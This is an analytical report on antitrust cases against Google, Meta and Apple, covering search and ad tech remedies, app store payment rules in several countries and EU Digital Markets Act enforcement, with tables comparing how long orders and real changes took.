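The rest of the judgment is meant to reduce the advantage Google gained from the contracts. Competitors that meet security standards and have a plan to compete in search can receive a one-time copy of certain data from Google's search index and some data on how people use the search engine, but not Google's algorithms or trained models. For five years they can also buy Google's search results and text ads to show to their own users (syndication). Each competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit then falls so that competitors have to build their own systems.

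#### Why it covers AI products

Chatbots barely came up in the 2023 trial. By the remedies hearing in May 2025, witnesses described them as the most likely threat to Google's search business, and an Apple executive testified that AI firms might become stronger competitors than existing search engines. Mehta worried that Google would use the same kinds of contract to make its own chatbot, Gemini, dominant. The contract limits therefore cover Gemini, and AI companies that plan to compete in search can apply for the data and the syndicated results.

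Google proposed including AI products in the contract limits, but it objects to sharing data with AI firms because the liability ruling did not cover their market. The government relies on the Microsoft settlement, which required Microsoft to disclose information to makers of server software even though withholding it had played no part in the finding of liability. The appeals court upheld that requirement in 2004. This precedent helps regulators because a market can change a great deal during five years of litigation.

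#### The appeal, and what is in force

Google filed notice of appeal in January 2026. *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), by the company's head of regulatory affairs, argues that people use Google because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality. The government and the states filed their own appeal in February. They have accepted the court's refusal to order the sale of Chrome, but they want the appeals court to reconsider whether to ban payments.

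The contract limits took effect on 3 February 2026 and remain in force. PYMNTS reports that Google asked to suspend only the data sharing and syndication obligations. Mehta denied that request in May, though Google can ask again. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that he did so because those obligations were still months from taking effect, so nobody could yet show what harm they might do. At the time of the denial, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026), Google had not had to provide any data because the technical committee Mehta set up had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who counts as a competitor. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also complained to the court that the government's proposals go further than the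 judgment.

When the government filed its final brief on 21 October 2026, the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument. Both sides have asked the court to prioritize the case and hear argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision before 2027 is therefore very unlikely. Kovacic and Hyman's 2022 forecast that the case would probably not be over before 2026 was correct.

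It is also too early to call the case a reversal. Google has had to drop exclusivity, but it can still outbid rivals for the default. Mehta acknowledged that Google's partners would have an incentive to stay because it can pay more, and that this could weaken his other remedies. If Apple and Samsung renew every year, Google will comply with the judgment and still keep most of what the old contracts gave it.

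### Google ad tech

Many websites sell advertising space through automatic auctions that run while a page loads. Google owns the leading software that publishers use to offer the space (the publisher ad server DFP), the leading exchange that runs the auctions (AdX), and tools that advertisers use to bid. AdX has typically kept about 20% of each sale. Publishers had to use DFP to get full access to the advertisers on AdX, and Google set auction rules that favoured its own exchange.

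The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and illegally tied its two products together. The government asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, release the auction logic of its publisher ad server, DFP, as open-source software, and eventually sell the rest of DFP. It also wanted half of Google's revenue from both products to go into a fund, partly to help publishers switch. On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order any divestiture.

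The court unsealed her full opinion two weeks later. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), a critical account, describes several reasons for the refusal. Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complex and require too much work from Google. She thought data sharing and interoperability (making Google's products work with rival ones) would achieve the same purpose. She agreed with Google that divestiture is not the usual remedy for illegal tying. The government had also not lined up a buyer for AdX. She also thought AI could disrupt advertising on the open web, although she accepted that this was at an earlier stage than in search.

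The point about tying is reasonable, since a court can end a tie by making a firm sell the products separately. That remedy achieved little in the case of Microsoft's media player, but Brinkema's remedies go considerably further than the Commission's did. The lack of a buyer seems a weaker reason, because interested companies testified that they could not commit before examining the business, which is normal for any large acquisition.

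The government had also presented evidence that Google replaced one unfair policy with another whenever customers objected, and that it had violated remedies imposed in other countries. According to Montoya, Brinkema answered that courts do not order break-ups to ensure that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. This is probably the most important disagreement in the case, because a behavioural remedy depends on the firm's cooperation. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that Department of Justice lawyers had warned that Google could adjust its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect.

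Under the ruling, DFP must share auction data with rival exchanges in real time and work as well with them as it does with AdX. Google's main buying tool for smaller advertisers can no longer steer bids to Google's own products unless that serves the advertiser's goals. The News International's *US Judge rejects Google Ad tech breakup* (2026) reports that Google must also appoint a compliance monitor. Brinkema set a six-year term, though the government had asked for 15 years. She left out the tool that large advertisers use and rejected most of the proposed protections against retaliation.

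Judge Brinkema gave the two sides 30 days to submit a joint final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Google's appeal has already come up in a related lawsuit by publishers, covered in Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The government has not ruled out its own appeal. So far, the case has gone no further than a formal order.

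### Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and agreed to buy WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. The FTC reviewed both purchases and let them go ahead. In December 2020, the FTC sued Meta, arguing that it had bought the two companies to eliminate them as competitors, and asked the court to make Meta sell both.

Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 and allowed an amended one to proceed. After a trial in spring 2025, he ruled for Meta that November. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a current monopoly, whatever its position when it made the purchases. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. But by the time of trial, posts from friends accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest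 went to videos and other posts like those on TikTok. Boasberg put these apps in one market and found that Meta did not dominate it.

The FTC has appealed. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that business groups have urged the appeals court not to revive the case. For now the case counts as a failure, because it has produced no order and no change in what Meta owns. The delay may be why the FTC lost, since TikTok was a much smaller competitor when Meta made the disputed purchases and was still growing quickly when the FTC sued.

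### Outcomes and delays

Times in the table run from the lawsuit for US cases and from the complaint for European ones, except the media player case, which runs from the Commission's own investigation in 2000. A plus sign marks a censored case, with time counted to early December 2026.

| Case | Formal order | Years to order | Years to real change | Furthest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1982 | 7.8 | 9.1 | Real change |
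| IBM (US) | None | – | – | Government dropped the case after 13 years |
| Microsoft (US) | 2002 | 4.5 | 4.5 or less | Real change in contracts, but the browser stayed in Windows |
| Microsoft, media player (EU) | 2004 | 4.1 | – | Nominal compliance |
| Microsoft, servers (EU) | 2004 | 5.3 | 8.9 | Real change |
| Microsoft, browsers (EU) | 2009 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Real change that lapsed after five years |
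| Google Search | 2025 | 5.1 | 6.1+ | Formal order, under appeal |
| Google ad tech | 2026 | 3.6 | 3.9+ | Formal order |
| Meta | None | – | – | Government lost at trial after 4.9 years, and appealed |

The two cases that took longest to produce real change, AT&T and Microsoft's servers, both had lasting results. The quickest change came from a commitment that Microsoft offered, which later expired. This pattern is what we would expect if firms settle quickly when a remedy does little harm to their business, but with so few cases it may be a coincidence.

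The Microsoft classifications are also debatable. If the main practice was building the browser into Windows, the American case counts as a failure, because the settlement never stopped it.

### Whether a failed case still restrains the firm

Supporters of antitrust enforcement often argue that a lawsuit can change a firm's behaviour even if the government never wins an order. IBM is the usual example. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would start charging separately for most of its software and services. This let independent software companies compete on price, and the law professor Tim Wu, among others, credits the case with helping to create the modern software industry.

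The timing fits, but IBM had begun planning the change before the lawsuit, when it already knew that the Department of Justice was investigating. The threat of a case may therefore have influenced IBM more than the 13 years of litigation did. The lawsuit also did not make IBM cautious in general. In 1971, while the case was pending, it introduced discounted leases with penalties for leaving early, which makers of compatible disk drives saw as an attack on their business.

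The equivalent claim about Microsoft is that the government failed to break up the company but left it too wary to use Windows against a young Google. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him, and that without it Microsoft would have built the leading phone operating system. But a founder has an obvious reason to blame the government for a missed opportunity, and Gates's distraction doesn't show that the case deterred Microsoft from acting against Google.

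A better test came in 2006, when Microsoft added a search box to Internet Explorer that defaulted to its own search engine on many computers. Google complained to the Department of Justice, which was overseeing the settlement, but the department decided not to act because users could easily switch search engines. Microsoft was evidently still willing to favour its own products, though the settlement protected computer makers that preferred to install a rival's.

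The Microsoft case doesn't seem to have deterred Google either. Google began paying Apple for exclusivity in 2005, four years after the appeals court condemned Microsoft's exclusive contracts. The court in the Google search case also found that Google trained employees to avoid creating "bad" evidence, so the company may have learned more from earlier cases about litigation than about how to treat competitors.

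IBM's separate pricing is therefore the only good candidate here for a reversal without an order. It could count as a success in a tally of all official challenges, but not in one limited to formal orders. The evidence does not justify assuming that other failed cases had similar hidden benefits.

### Why break-ups are rare

The government sought structural remedies in all six American cases. One court ordered a break-up over the firm's objections, in the Microsoft case, but the order was overturned on appeal. AT&T agreed to its break-up in a settlement. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts the three most recent attempts, two against Google and one against Meta, as defeats for the government, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

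Critics blame the judges. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, faults two judges for letting Google keep the means of breaking the law after they found that it had done so. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases. Mehta's refusal to ban payments is probably the best evidence for this view. He thought a ban could revive competition but rejected it because it might harm phone makers, browser companies and their customers, though he admitted that he could not predict this harm with any certainty. A speculative risk was thus enough to defeat a lesser remedy than divestiture, for which the government had to provide strong proof of causation.

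The government's appeal targets this reasoning, citing a 1961 Supreme Court decision involving the chemical company du Pont. The Court held that courts must restore competition, and that hardship to private parties matters only when choosing between remedies that would each be effective. The government says Mehta never decided whether his remedies would work without a payment ban. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google’s Liability* (2026) similarly criticizes Mehta for leaving in place the payments he had condemned in his own liability ruling. Mehta said he might reconsider a ban if competition does not recover, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that nobody knows when he could do so or what would trigger it.

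Critics of break-ups argue that they are seldom justified for integrated firms. Most of the divestitures Crandall counted had an obvious place to divide the firm, but Google does not. Google built much of its advertising system to work as a unit, and it estimates that its ad exchange handles 55 million requests per second. A badly planned separation could hurt the publishers it was supposed to help. If a firm became dominant mostly by lawful means, splitting it would also take away more than it gained by breaking the law.

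New competition has strengthened this argument in all three recent cases. Mehta was more willing to let Google keep paying for defaults because AI companies had the money to compete, Brinkema expected AI to disrupt web advertising, and TikTok helped Meta win outright. Judges may be right to avoid drastic remedies when a market is changing quickly. But cases take so long that almost any technology market has time to change, and the new competitor may never become strong enough to make up for the missing remedy. The government warns that Google could use its monopoly profits to suppress AI rivals while they still have a chance to compete with it.

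Investors do not seem to think the courts have hurt Google much. The share price of Google's parent company rose 45% between Mehta's remedies decision and Brinkema's ruling a year later, though much of that rise came from enthusiasm about AI.

These six cases don't show who is right, because no court has broken up a modern integrated technology firm to provide a comparison with the behavioural remedies. The critics will have a much stronger argument if Google still handles about 90% of American searches when the judgment expires. The forecast is the same, however, whether judges are timid or sensibly cautious, since either way they require a level of proof that the government has not met in any contested case here that survived appeal. The chance of a court-ordered break-up in the next such case is therefore probably well below the one in six that AT&T's settlement would suggest.

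## App store payment rules in several countries

An order to change one contract rule requires much less of a firm than a break-up does. App store payment rules are the best case for comparing the ways to obtain such an order, because private plaintiffs, competition authorities and legislatures have all challenged the same practice at the same two companies within about seven years.

### The practice and what it earns

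Apple and Google required any app that sold digital goods, such as game currency or subscriptions, to use the store's own payment system, and they kept 15% to 30% of each sale. They also barred developers from telling users inside the app that the same item cost less on a website, a restriction called an anti-steering rule. This protected the commission, since most users will not look for a cheaper offer they have never heard of.

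The standard rate was 30%. Both companies charged 15% on a small developer's sales and on many subscriptions.

Neither company publishes its commission income. Nylen, Stohr and Gurman (2024), in *‘Fortnite’ maker Epic Games to contest Apple’s ‘27% tax’ on outside payments*, cite a forecast of $182 billion in worldwide in-app spending for 2024. A commission of 15% to 30% on that amount would be very roughly $27 billion to $55 billion. According to court filings unsealed in 2021, Google's store had revenue of $11.2 billion and operating income of about $7 billion in 2019. The business costs little to run relative to its revenue, so both firms had good reason to defend it.

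### Epic v. Apple

In August 2020 Epic added its own, cheaper payment option to its game Fortnite, which broke the rules of Apple's and Google's app stores. Both companies removed the game, and Epic sued them the same day.

In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's request to use other payment systems inside its iPhone apps, and Apple can still require its own system for purchases inside an app. She struck down only Apple's anti-steering rule, because it kept users from making an informed choice. Her injunction stopped Apple from prohibiting buttons, links and "other calls to action" that lead to other ways to pay, but it did not mention commissions.

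Apple lost its appeal against the injunction in April 2023 and began planning how to comply. According to the appeals court's later opinion, reprinted in Apple's Supreme Court appendix, Apple set a fee that it expected few developers to accept. It also studied "breakage", the share of customers who give up when a link sends them to a website. Above a certain level of breakage, a developer would lose more from using links than it saved in commission.

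Apple's restrictions on links made users more likely to abandon a purchase. A link could appear only once in an app, could not appear on the pages where users were shopping, and could not log the user in automatically. Anyone who tapped it saw a full-screen warning, which Apple staff had discussed making "scarier". Apple also cited a consultants' report to support its rate, but the report is dated January 2024, and Apple appears to have chosen the rate in July 2023.

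The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 16 January 2024, and Apple introduced the plan that day. Epic went back to court two months later. After hearings in May 2024 and February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025. She barred the fee, lifted most of the restrictions on links, and referred Apple and one of its officers to prosecutors for a possible criminal case.

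The delay to order was therefore 1.1 years, and the delay to change was 4.7 years. Appeals took up 28 months of the time between the order and the change, and nominal compliance took up another 15 months.

### A ten-dollar purchase

Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, estimated that an outside payment processor costs 3% to 6%, according to Nylen and colleagues. On a $10 in-app purchase, that would be $0.30 to $0.60.

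| Period and method | Apple | Payment processor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order, inside the app | $3.00 | Included | $7.00 |
| January 2024 to April 2025, by link | $2.70 | $0.30–0.60 | $6.70–7.00 |
| Since the contempt ruling, by link | $0 | $0.30–0.60 | $9.40–9.70 |
| If the court approves Apple's 2026 proposal, by link | $1.50 | $0.30–0.60 | $7.90–8.20 |

Under the 27% fee, a developer with the cheapest processor would earn as much through links as through Apple's system only if every customer completed the purchase. If 100 customers each wanted to spend $10 and the warning screen put off ten of them, the developer would earn at most $630 through links, compared with $700 through Apple's system. Any discount would reduce its earnings further, even though offering discounts was the reason for telling users about other ways to pay.

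The example also suggests why Apple combined the fee with the restrictions. Without the fee, links would pay off for the developer unless more than about a quarter of customers abandoned the purchase, but with it, losing even one customer made links unprofitable.

### The fight over what Apple can charge

In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding. The court interpreted "prohibit" to include severely hindering something. It compared Apple's fee to Maryland's attempt to tax the Bank of the United States two centuries ago, since a large enough fee can prevent a purchase just as a large enough tax can destroy a bank.

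However, the court thought that a permanent ban on all fees went too far, because a civil contempt order must let the firm end the sanction by complying, and this one did not. The court told Gonzalez Rogers to work out a fee based on Apple's necessary costs, and suggested that Apple charge nothing until she approves one.

Apple has since tried to delay that decision. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee*, quotes reports that in April 2026 Apple offered to keep charging nothing while it went to the Supreme Court. It made this offer despite arguing that the order costs it billions of dollars. One explanation is that Apple fears a low official rate more than temporarily charging nothing. The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding* notes that regulators in the EU, Brazil, India and the UK have also challenged Apple's control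 of app payments, and they could cite an American rate.

The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear the contempt question but let the fee proceedings continue. In August, Apple proposed to charge most larger developers 15% on outside purchases. MacDailyNews' *U.S. Supreme Court clears path for App Store commission showdown* (2026) lists lower rates of 10% for subscription renewals and certain programmes, and 5% for small businesses. Epic asked for documents showing how Apple set these rates. According to reports that Tsai collected, a search using agreed terms returned 122,884 documents, and Apple withheld more than 122,000 of them as irrelevant. Epic has asked the judge to impose daily fines.

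This uncertainty probably reduces the value of the current zero fee. Epic has told the appeals court that most developers are holding off until they know what Apple will charge. Developers have less reason to redesign an app's checkout if the saving might disappear within a year.

### Contempt and the spirit of an order

In its Supreme Court reply brief, Apple (2026) argues that contempt requires "clear notice of the specific conduct prohibited", and the injunction did not mention commissions. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Court, took neither side but agreed with Apple that violating an order's spirit is not enough for contempt, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026).

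Epic answers that Apple's rule would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). A judge would have to foresee every way around an order or issue a new order each time a company found one. A coalition of 32 states and the District of Columbia supports Epic, as do Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

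Both arguments have some merit. A firm should be able to tell from an order what it must not do. But Apple's own documents make it hard to believe that it misunderstood this one, and a standard that protects honest confusion would also protect a firm that deliberately looks for ways around an order's wording.

A win for Apple would not necessarily bring back the 27% fee. The appeals court found that two of Apple's restrictions on links broke the injunction's actual wording, so part of the contempt finding could survive. Gonzalez Rogers could also amend the injunction to cover fees. The appeals court expects the proceedings over the fee to look much the same whoever wins. The ruling, which The Next Web expects by June 2027, may affect future orders more than this one.

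### Whether the stores are owed a fee

Apple and Google argue that the commission pays for software tools, access to users and security checks, as well as payment processing. Developers would still get everything but the payment processing if the customer paid on a website, so on this view, a link with no fee lets them use the store for free.

American courts have accepted part of the argument. In 2021 Gonzalez Rogers described Apple's payment system as a way to collect a licence fee, and said Apple could charge developers a commission even without that system. By 2025 she thought Apple had lost its chance to set a price for its technology, because it had first chosen the result it wanted and then justified it.

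The appeals court gave Apple another chance to charge for purchases made through external links, but set narrow limits. Apple can recover some compensation for technology that these purchases use directly. Most of that technology already serves in-app purchases, so the judge should reduce the amount. Apple cannot charge for the security and privacy features it offers for external links.

Apple also argued that a ban on commissions unconstitutionally takes its property without compensation. The court rejected this argument, partly because Apple still earns money from selling devices and from purchases inside apps. And Apple could not have counted on commissions from outside purchases when it built the iPhone's software, because it did not allow those purchases.

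The remaining dispute is whether the fee should reflect Apple's costs or the value that developers receive. *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that the fee would be zero if it covered only the direct costs of links, and that Apple objects because this would ignore the value it provides. But Apple takes no commission on physical goods, so a shop selling shoes through an iPhone app pays nothing on its sales even though it uses many of the same tools as a game developer. Apple could reply that it has to recover its costs somewhere and that digital goods can bear the charge. That is a reasonable way to run a business, but it means the 30% commission never measured what each developer used.

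European officials have also accepted a limited fee. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let developers, free of charge, tell users about other offers. The Commission still allows Google to charge for helping a developer find a new customer, but it decided in 2026 that Google's fees were too high and lasted too long.

### Epic v. Google

In December 2023, a jury in Epic's case against Google found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution and payments on Android phones. The jury considered a market limited to Android, whereas Gonzalez Rogers, in the Apple case, had considered mobile game purchases on both companies' systems, where Apple had a large competitor.

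In October 2024 Judge James Donato issued a three-year injunction requiring Google to let American developers use other payment systems and tell users about cheaper offers. Google also had to carry rival app stores inside its own store. An appeals court upheld the injunction in July 2025, and the payment rules took effect that October, 5.2 years after Epic sued.

A month later, Epic and Google asked Donato to replace parts of the injunction with terms they had agreed. The terms included lower fees in many countries and an easier way to install rival stores. In return, Google would no longer have to carry those stores in its own. Donato was sceptical. Technology Law's *Update Your App* reports that the two companies withdrew the request on 14 July 2026. The 2024 injunction therefore remains in place until it expires in November 2027.

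The injunction did not set a commission, and Google has introduced one. Since 1 October 2026, American developers who take outside payments have owed Google 10% on subscriptions and on their first $1 million of annual earnings. On other purchases, they owe 20% for users who newly install the app and 25% for existing users. Both rates are 5 percentage points lower for developers who join certain Google programmes.

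On a $10 purchase by a new user, the developer keeps $7.40 to $7.70 after the 20% fee and payment processing, compared with $7.00 under the old 30% rate. For an existing user, the developer keeps $6.90 to $7.20, so using an outside payment processor may save nothing. It may also save little or nothing on subscriptions, because Google's previous rate was 15%, and the 10% rate plus processing comes to 13% to 16%. The savings should grow as new users replace existing ones, but Google has kept most of its commission.

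Google lost much more heavily in court than Apple did, yet it can charge for outside purchases and Apple currently cannot. The most likely reason is that Apple chose a fee that made links to outside purchases pointless and was found to have planned that effect. Google's fees are lower, and no judge has ruled that they violate the injunction.

### South Korea and the Netherlands

In August 2021, South Korea became the first country to pass a law banning large app stores from forcing developers to use a particular payment system. Legislators had introduced bills in mid-2020. The law set no limit on commissions. Google allowed other payment systems that December and lowered its usual commission by 4 percentage points on purchases made through them. Apple did much the same in June 2022, charging 26%. Because the reductions were so small, developers who paid their own payment processor 4% or more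 saved nothing.

Google also blocked apps from linking to web payment pages, and in 2022 it refused to approve updates to KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, because the app contained such a link. In October 2023 the Korean regulator proposed fines totalling 68 billion won (about $50 million) for the two companies, but had not imposed them by mid-2025. The law came quickly, but the companies complied only nominally.

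The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, opened an investigation into Apple in April 2019 and narrowed it to dating apps. In August 2021 it ordered Apple to let those apps use other payment systems in the Netherlands. Apple missed the deadline in January 2022, and the ACM fined it €5 million a week until the fines reached the €50 million maximum.

The fines changed some of Apple's terms. In March 2022, Apple stopped requiring developers to build a separate version of their app for Dutch users. But it still charged 27% on outside payments, and the ACM accepted the revised terms in June 2022 with that fee included. Apple had spent €50 million defending its terms for Dutch dating apps, a sum that is hard to justify by those apps alone but small compared with the cost of setting an example for other regulators.

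### Japan and the European Union

Japan's parliament passed a smartphone law in June 2024, less than two months after the government submitted the bill in April, but officials had been studying the market since 2021. The law, which requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores and payment systems, took effect on 18 December 2025. The Japan Fair Trade Commission spent much of the 18 months between passage and that date writing guidelines and discussing compliance with the companies.

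Apple lowered its rates in Japan when the law took effect. Larger developers now pay 15% on purchases through a web link and 21% on purchases through another payment system inside the app. They pay a total of 26% with Apple's own system, down from 30%. The 15% rate for links matches the one Apple has proposed in the United States.

The same regulator had already obtained a smaller change in September 2021, when it closed a five-year investigation after Apple agreed to let "reader" apps, such as those for books, music and video, link to their own websites. Apple applied the change worldwide and charged no commission on the resulting sales. Apple gave up little, because many of these apps, including Netflix and Spotify, had already stopped selling subscriptions through Apple.

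In the EU, the Commission first used ordinary competition law. Spotify complained about Apple's anti-steering rules in March 2019, and five years later the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion and ordered it to drop the rules for music apps. The Digital Markets Act applied by then, and the Commission used it to open an investigation into Apple's steering terms for all apps in March 2024. It fined Apple €500 million in April 2025. That June, Apple announced new terms with several fees totalling at most 20% of an outside purchase. Apple has appealed against the fine.

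The case against Google began on the same day as the one against Apple but took more than twice as long. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €430 million and gave it 60 days to comply or face possible further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also covers a separate fine over search results, calls Google's latest steering terms "good progress towards compliance", though the Commission had not yet decided whether they were good enough.

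### Which routes moved the money

Delays in the table run from the lawsuit, the bill or the opening of the regulator's case. "Partial" means the firm cut its commission on outside purchases but still charges one. The count for Google's unfinished EU case stops at the July 2026 decision.

| Case | Route | Years to order | Years to change | Commission left on outside purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
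| Apple, United States | Private lawsuit, then contempt | 1.1 | 4.7 | None until the court approves a fee |
| Google, United States | Private lawsuit | 4.2 | 5.2 (partial) | 10% to 25% |
| Apple and Google, South Korea | Statute | About 1 | – | Up to 26% |
| Apple, Netherlands | Competition authority | 2.4 | – | 27% |
| Apple, Japan | Statute | 0.1 | 1.6 (partial) | 15% by link, 21% inside the app |
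| Apple, EU | Decision under the DMA | 1.1 | 1.3 (partial) | Up to 20% |
| Google, EU | Decision under the DMA | 2.3 | 2.3+ | Under review |

The European delays look short because they are counted from a date after the law came into force. Counting from December 2020, when the Commission proposed the DMA, would add 3.3 years to each.

No type of authority was clearly better than the others at lowering Apple's commission. A judge, a legislature and a competition authority each required Apple to allow other ways to pay but didn't limit what it could charge. In all three places, Apple set a fee of 26% or 27%, which was its usual commission minus roughly the cost of processing a payment. The fee fell further where officials examined it directly, as Gonzalez Rogers did in the contempt case and the European Commission did under the DMA. Japan may be another example, since its regulator discussed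 the terms with Apple at length.

Timing is another possible explanation. Apple and Google set all the fees of 26% or 27% before the contempt ruling in April 2025 and all the lower ones after it. They may have concluded that a token discount would no longer be accepted anywhere, regardless of local law. There are too few cases to separate the effect of timing from the effect of examining the fee.

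Only Apple's American case is clearly a real change, and it could lapse. Apple's 15% fee on links in Japan is borderline, because it keeps half of the old 30%. Elsewhere, Apple and Google still take most of the old commission on at least some outside purchases, even where developers are better off than before. The seven cases are not independent tests of regulation, because both companies watch what each country accepts and reuse their terms.

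## European rules on self-preferencing and interoperability

Kovacic and Hyman reported that many commentators expect rules written in advance to work faster than lawsuits. The EU provides a fairly direct test, because the European Commission has challenged Google's self-preferencing in both ways, first under competition law and then under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Google gives its own services, such as price comparison and hotel search, more prominent places in its search results than it gives similar services from other firms. The DMA also requires gatekeepers to make some of their services interoperable with other firms' products.

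### How the Digital Markets Act works

The process starts when a company notifies the Commission that one of its services has passed size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission then issues a designation decision listing the services that the act covers. The September 2023 decision for Google listed eight, among them Search, Android and YouTube.

A gatekeeper has six months to comply with the duties in Articles 5 to 7 of the act. For Google, that period ended on 7 March 2024, according to the European Commission's 2026 decision on Google Search (*Case DMA.100193*). Google must report on its measures every year and show that they are effective.

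When a duty is too general to enforce without more detail, the Commission can issue a specification decision that sets out exactly what the gatekeeper must do. It does not have to find a violation first, and the act gives it six months from opening proceedings to issue the decision.

If the Commission suspects a violation, it opens an investigation and sends the company its preliminary findings. The act sets a target of 12 months for a final decision, which can include a fine and an order to stop. A company that ignores the order risks periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The Commission has to adopt another decision to impose these payments.

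The Commission's last resort is a structural remedy, such as a break-up. It can open an investigation that may lead to one if a gatekeeper receives three non-compliance decisions within eight years. Google received its first two non-compliance decisions on the same day in July 2026, one for search and one for its app store fees.

### Google Shopping under competition law

Foundem, a British price comparison site, complained to the Commission about Google in November 2009. The Commission opened proceedings a year later. It then spent much of 2013 and 2014 in settlement talks that failed, and sent formal charges only in April 2015.

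In June 2017 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance by giving its own comparison shopping service a prominent place in search results while demoting rival services. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to end the abuse. Google lost its first appeal in 2021 and its last in September 2024.

Google changed its results in September 2017, before the appeals were decided. It kept its box of product ads at the top of the page but let other comparison services bid for places in it, and its own shopping service had to bid as well. The Commission monitored this arrangement for years without ruling that it violated the order.

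On 1 July 2026, Stockholm's Patent and Market Court decided a damages claim against Google by PriceRunner, a comparison site now owned by the payments company Klarna. PPC Land's *Google loses 950 million pounds as court finds shopping abuse never stopped* (2026) reports that the court found Google's 2017 changes had never ended the abuse. The award was about €1.3 billion before interest, roughly a quarter of what PriceRunner had claimed, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* (2026).

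Google maintains that it complied, and told a tribunal hearing a similar claim that it had acted to end the anticompetitive practices, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. If Google is right, the practice ended 7.9 years after Foundem's complaint. PriceRunner alleged that it continued until the end of 2023, more than 14 years after the complaint, according to the Swedish Courts' *Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner* (2026).

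### Google Search under the DMA

The DMA's ban on self-preferencing grew out of the Shopping case. The Commission opened an investigation into Google on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the ban began to apply. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €460 million and gave the company 60 days to comply.

The new decision covers more than shopping. PPC Land (2026), which summarises all 153 pages, lists nine Google services, including flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and a solitaire game. For each one, the Commission asked whether the service was distinct from the search engine, whether other firms offered something similar, and whether Google treated its own version more favourably.

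This test let the Commission skip the slowest parts of a competition case, such as defining a market and showing harm. The Commission decided whether another firm's service was "similar" to Google's by comparing what the services do. Google had argued that a service is similar only if users see it as an alternative, which would have required market analysis.

Google also argued that its units were search results in another format. A search engine can answer a question directly, so in Google's view a table of flights is as much a search result as a link. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but decided that a unit becomes a separate service once people can use it to filter and compare offers with a view to buying, or to do something unrelated to searching, such as playing a game.

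The decision also undermines Google's defence of its 2017 changes. Only comparison services can bid for places in the product ads box, but most of the ads there lead straight to a shop, and an insignificant share lead to a comparison site. The comparison service therefore acts more like an advertising agency than a destination for shoppers. The Commission held that Google does not treat rivals equally if it makes them become its business partners, without a good reason, to get equal prominence.

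#### Which system was faster

| | Competition law | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint or bill | November 2009 | December 2020 |
| Proceedings opened | November 2010 | March 2024 |
| Decision | June 2017 | July 2026 |
| Years from opening to decision | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Years from complaint or bill to decision | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Google services covered | 1 | 9 |
| Fine | €2.42 billion | €460 million |
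| Years from complaint or bill to real change | 7.9 to more than 14 (disputed) | 5.7 (partial) |

The DMA case took about a third as long as the earlier case when measured from the opening of proceedings, and about three-quarters as long when measured from the earlier complaint and the DMA bill. The shorter count is relevant when a ban already exists, while the longer one is a better guide to how long a new ban would take. Even the longer count understates the time the DMA needed, because its drafters could build on a case that had already taken the Commission more than seven years.

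On the other hand, legislators have to pass a law only once. The Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta on the same day as the Google ones. It finished two of them in 13 months, compared with an average of 5.6 years for an abuse case under competition law. One concerned Apple's rules on steering users to cheaper offers, and the other concerned Meta's demand that users consent to tracking or pay. The Commission closed a third, on how Apple let users choose a browser, after Apple changed its design.

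None of this met the act's 12-month target, and the search case took 28 months. PPC Land's *18 groups warn EU Commission act on Google's search non-compliance now* covers a March 2026 letter in which industry and consumer groups complained that the decision was about a year overdue. Google had made no further changes since March 2024, according to its own compliance reports, and it paid nothing for the delay until it was fined.

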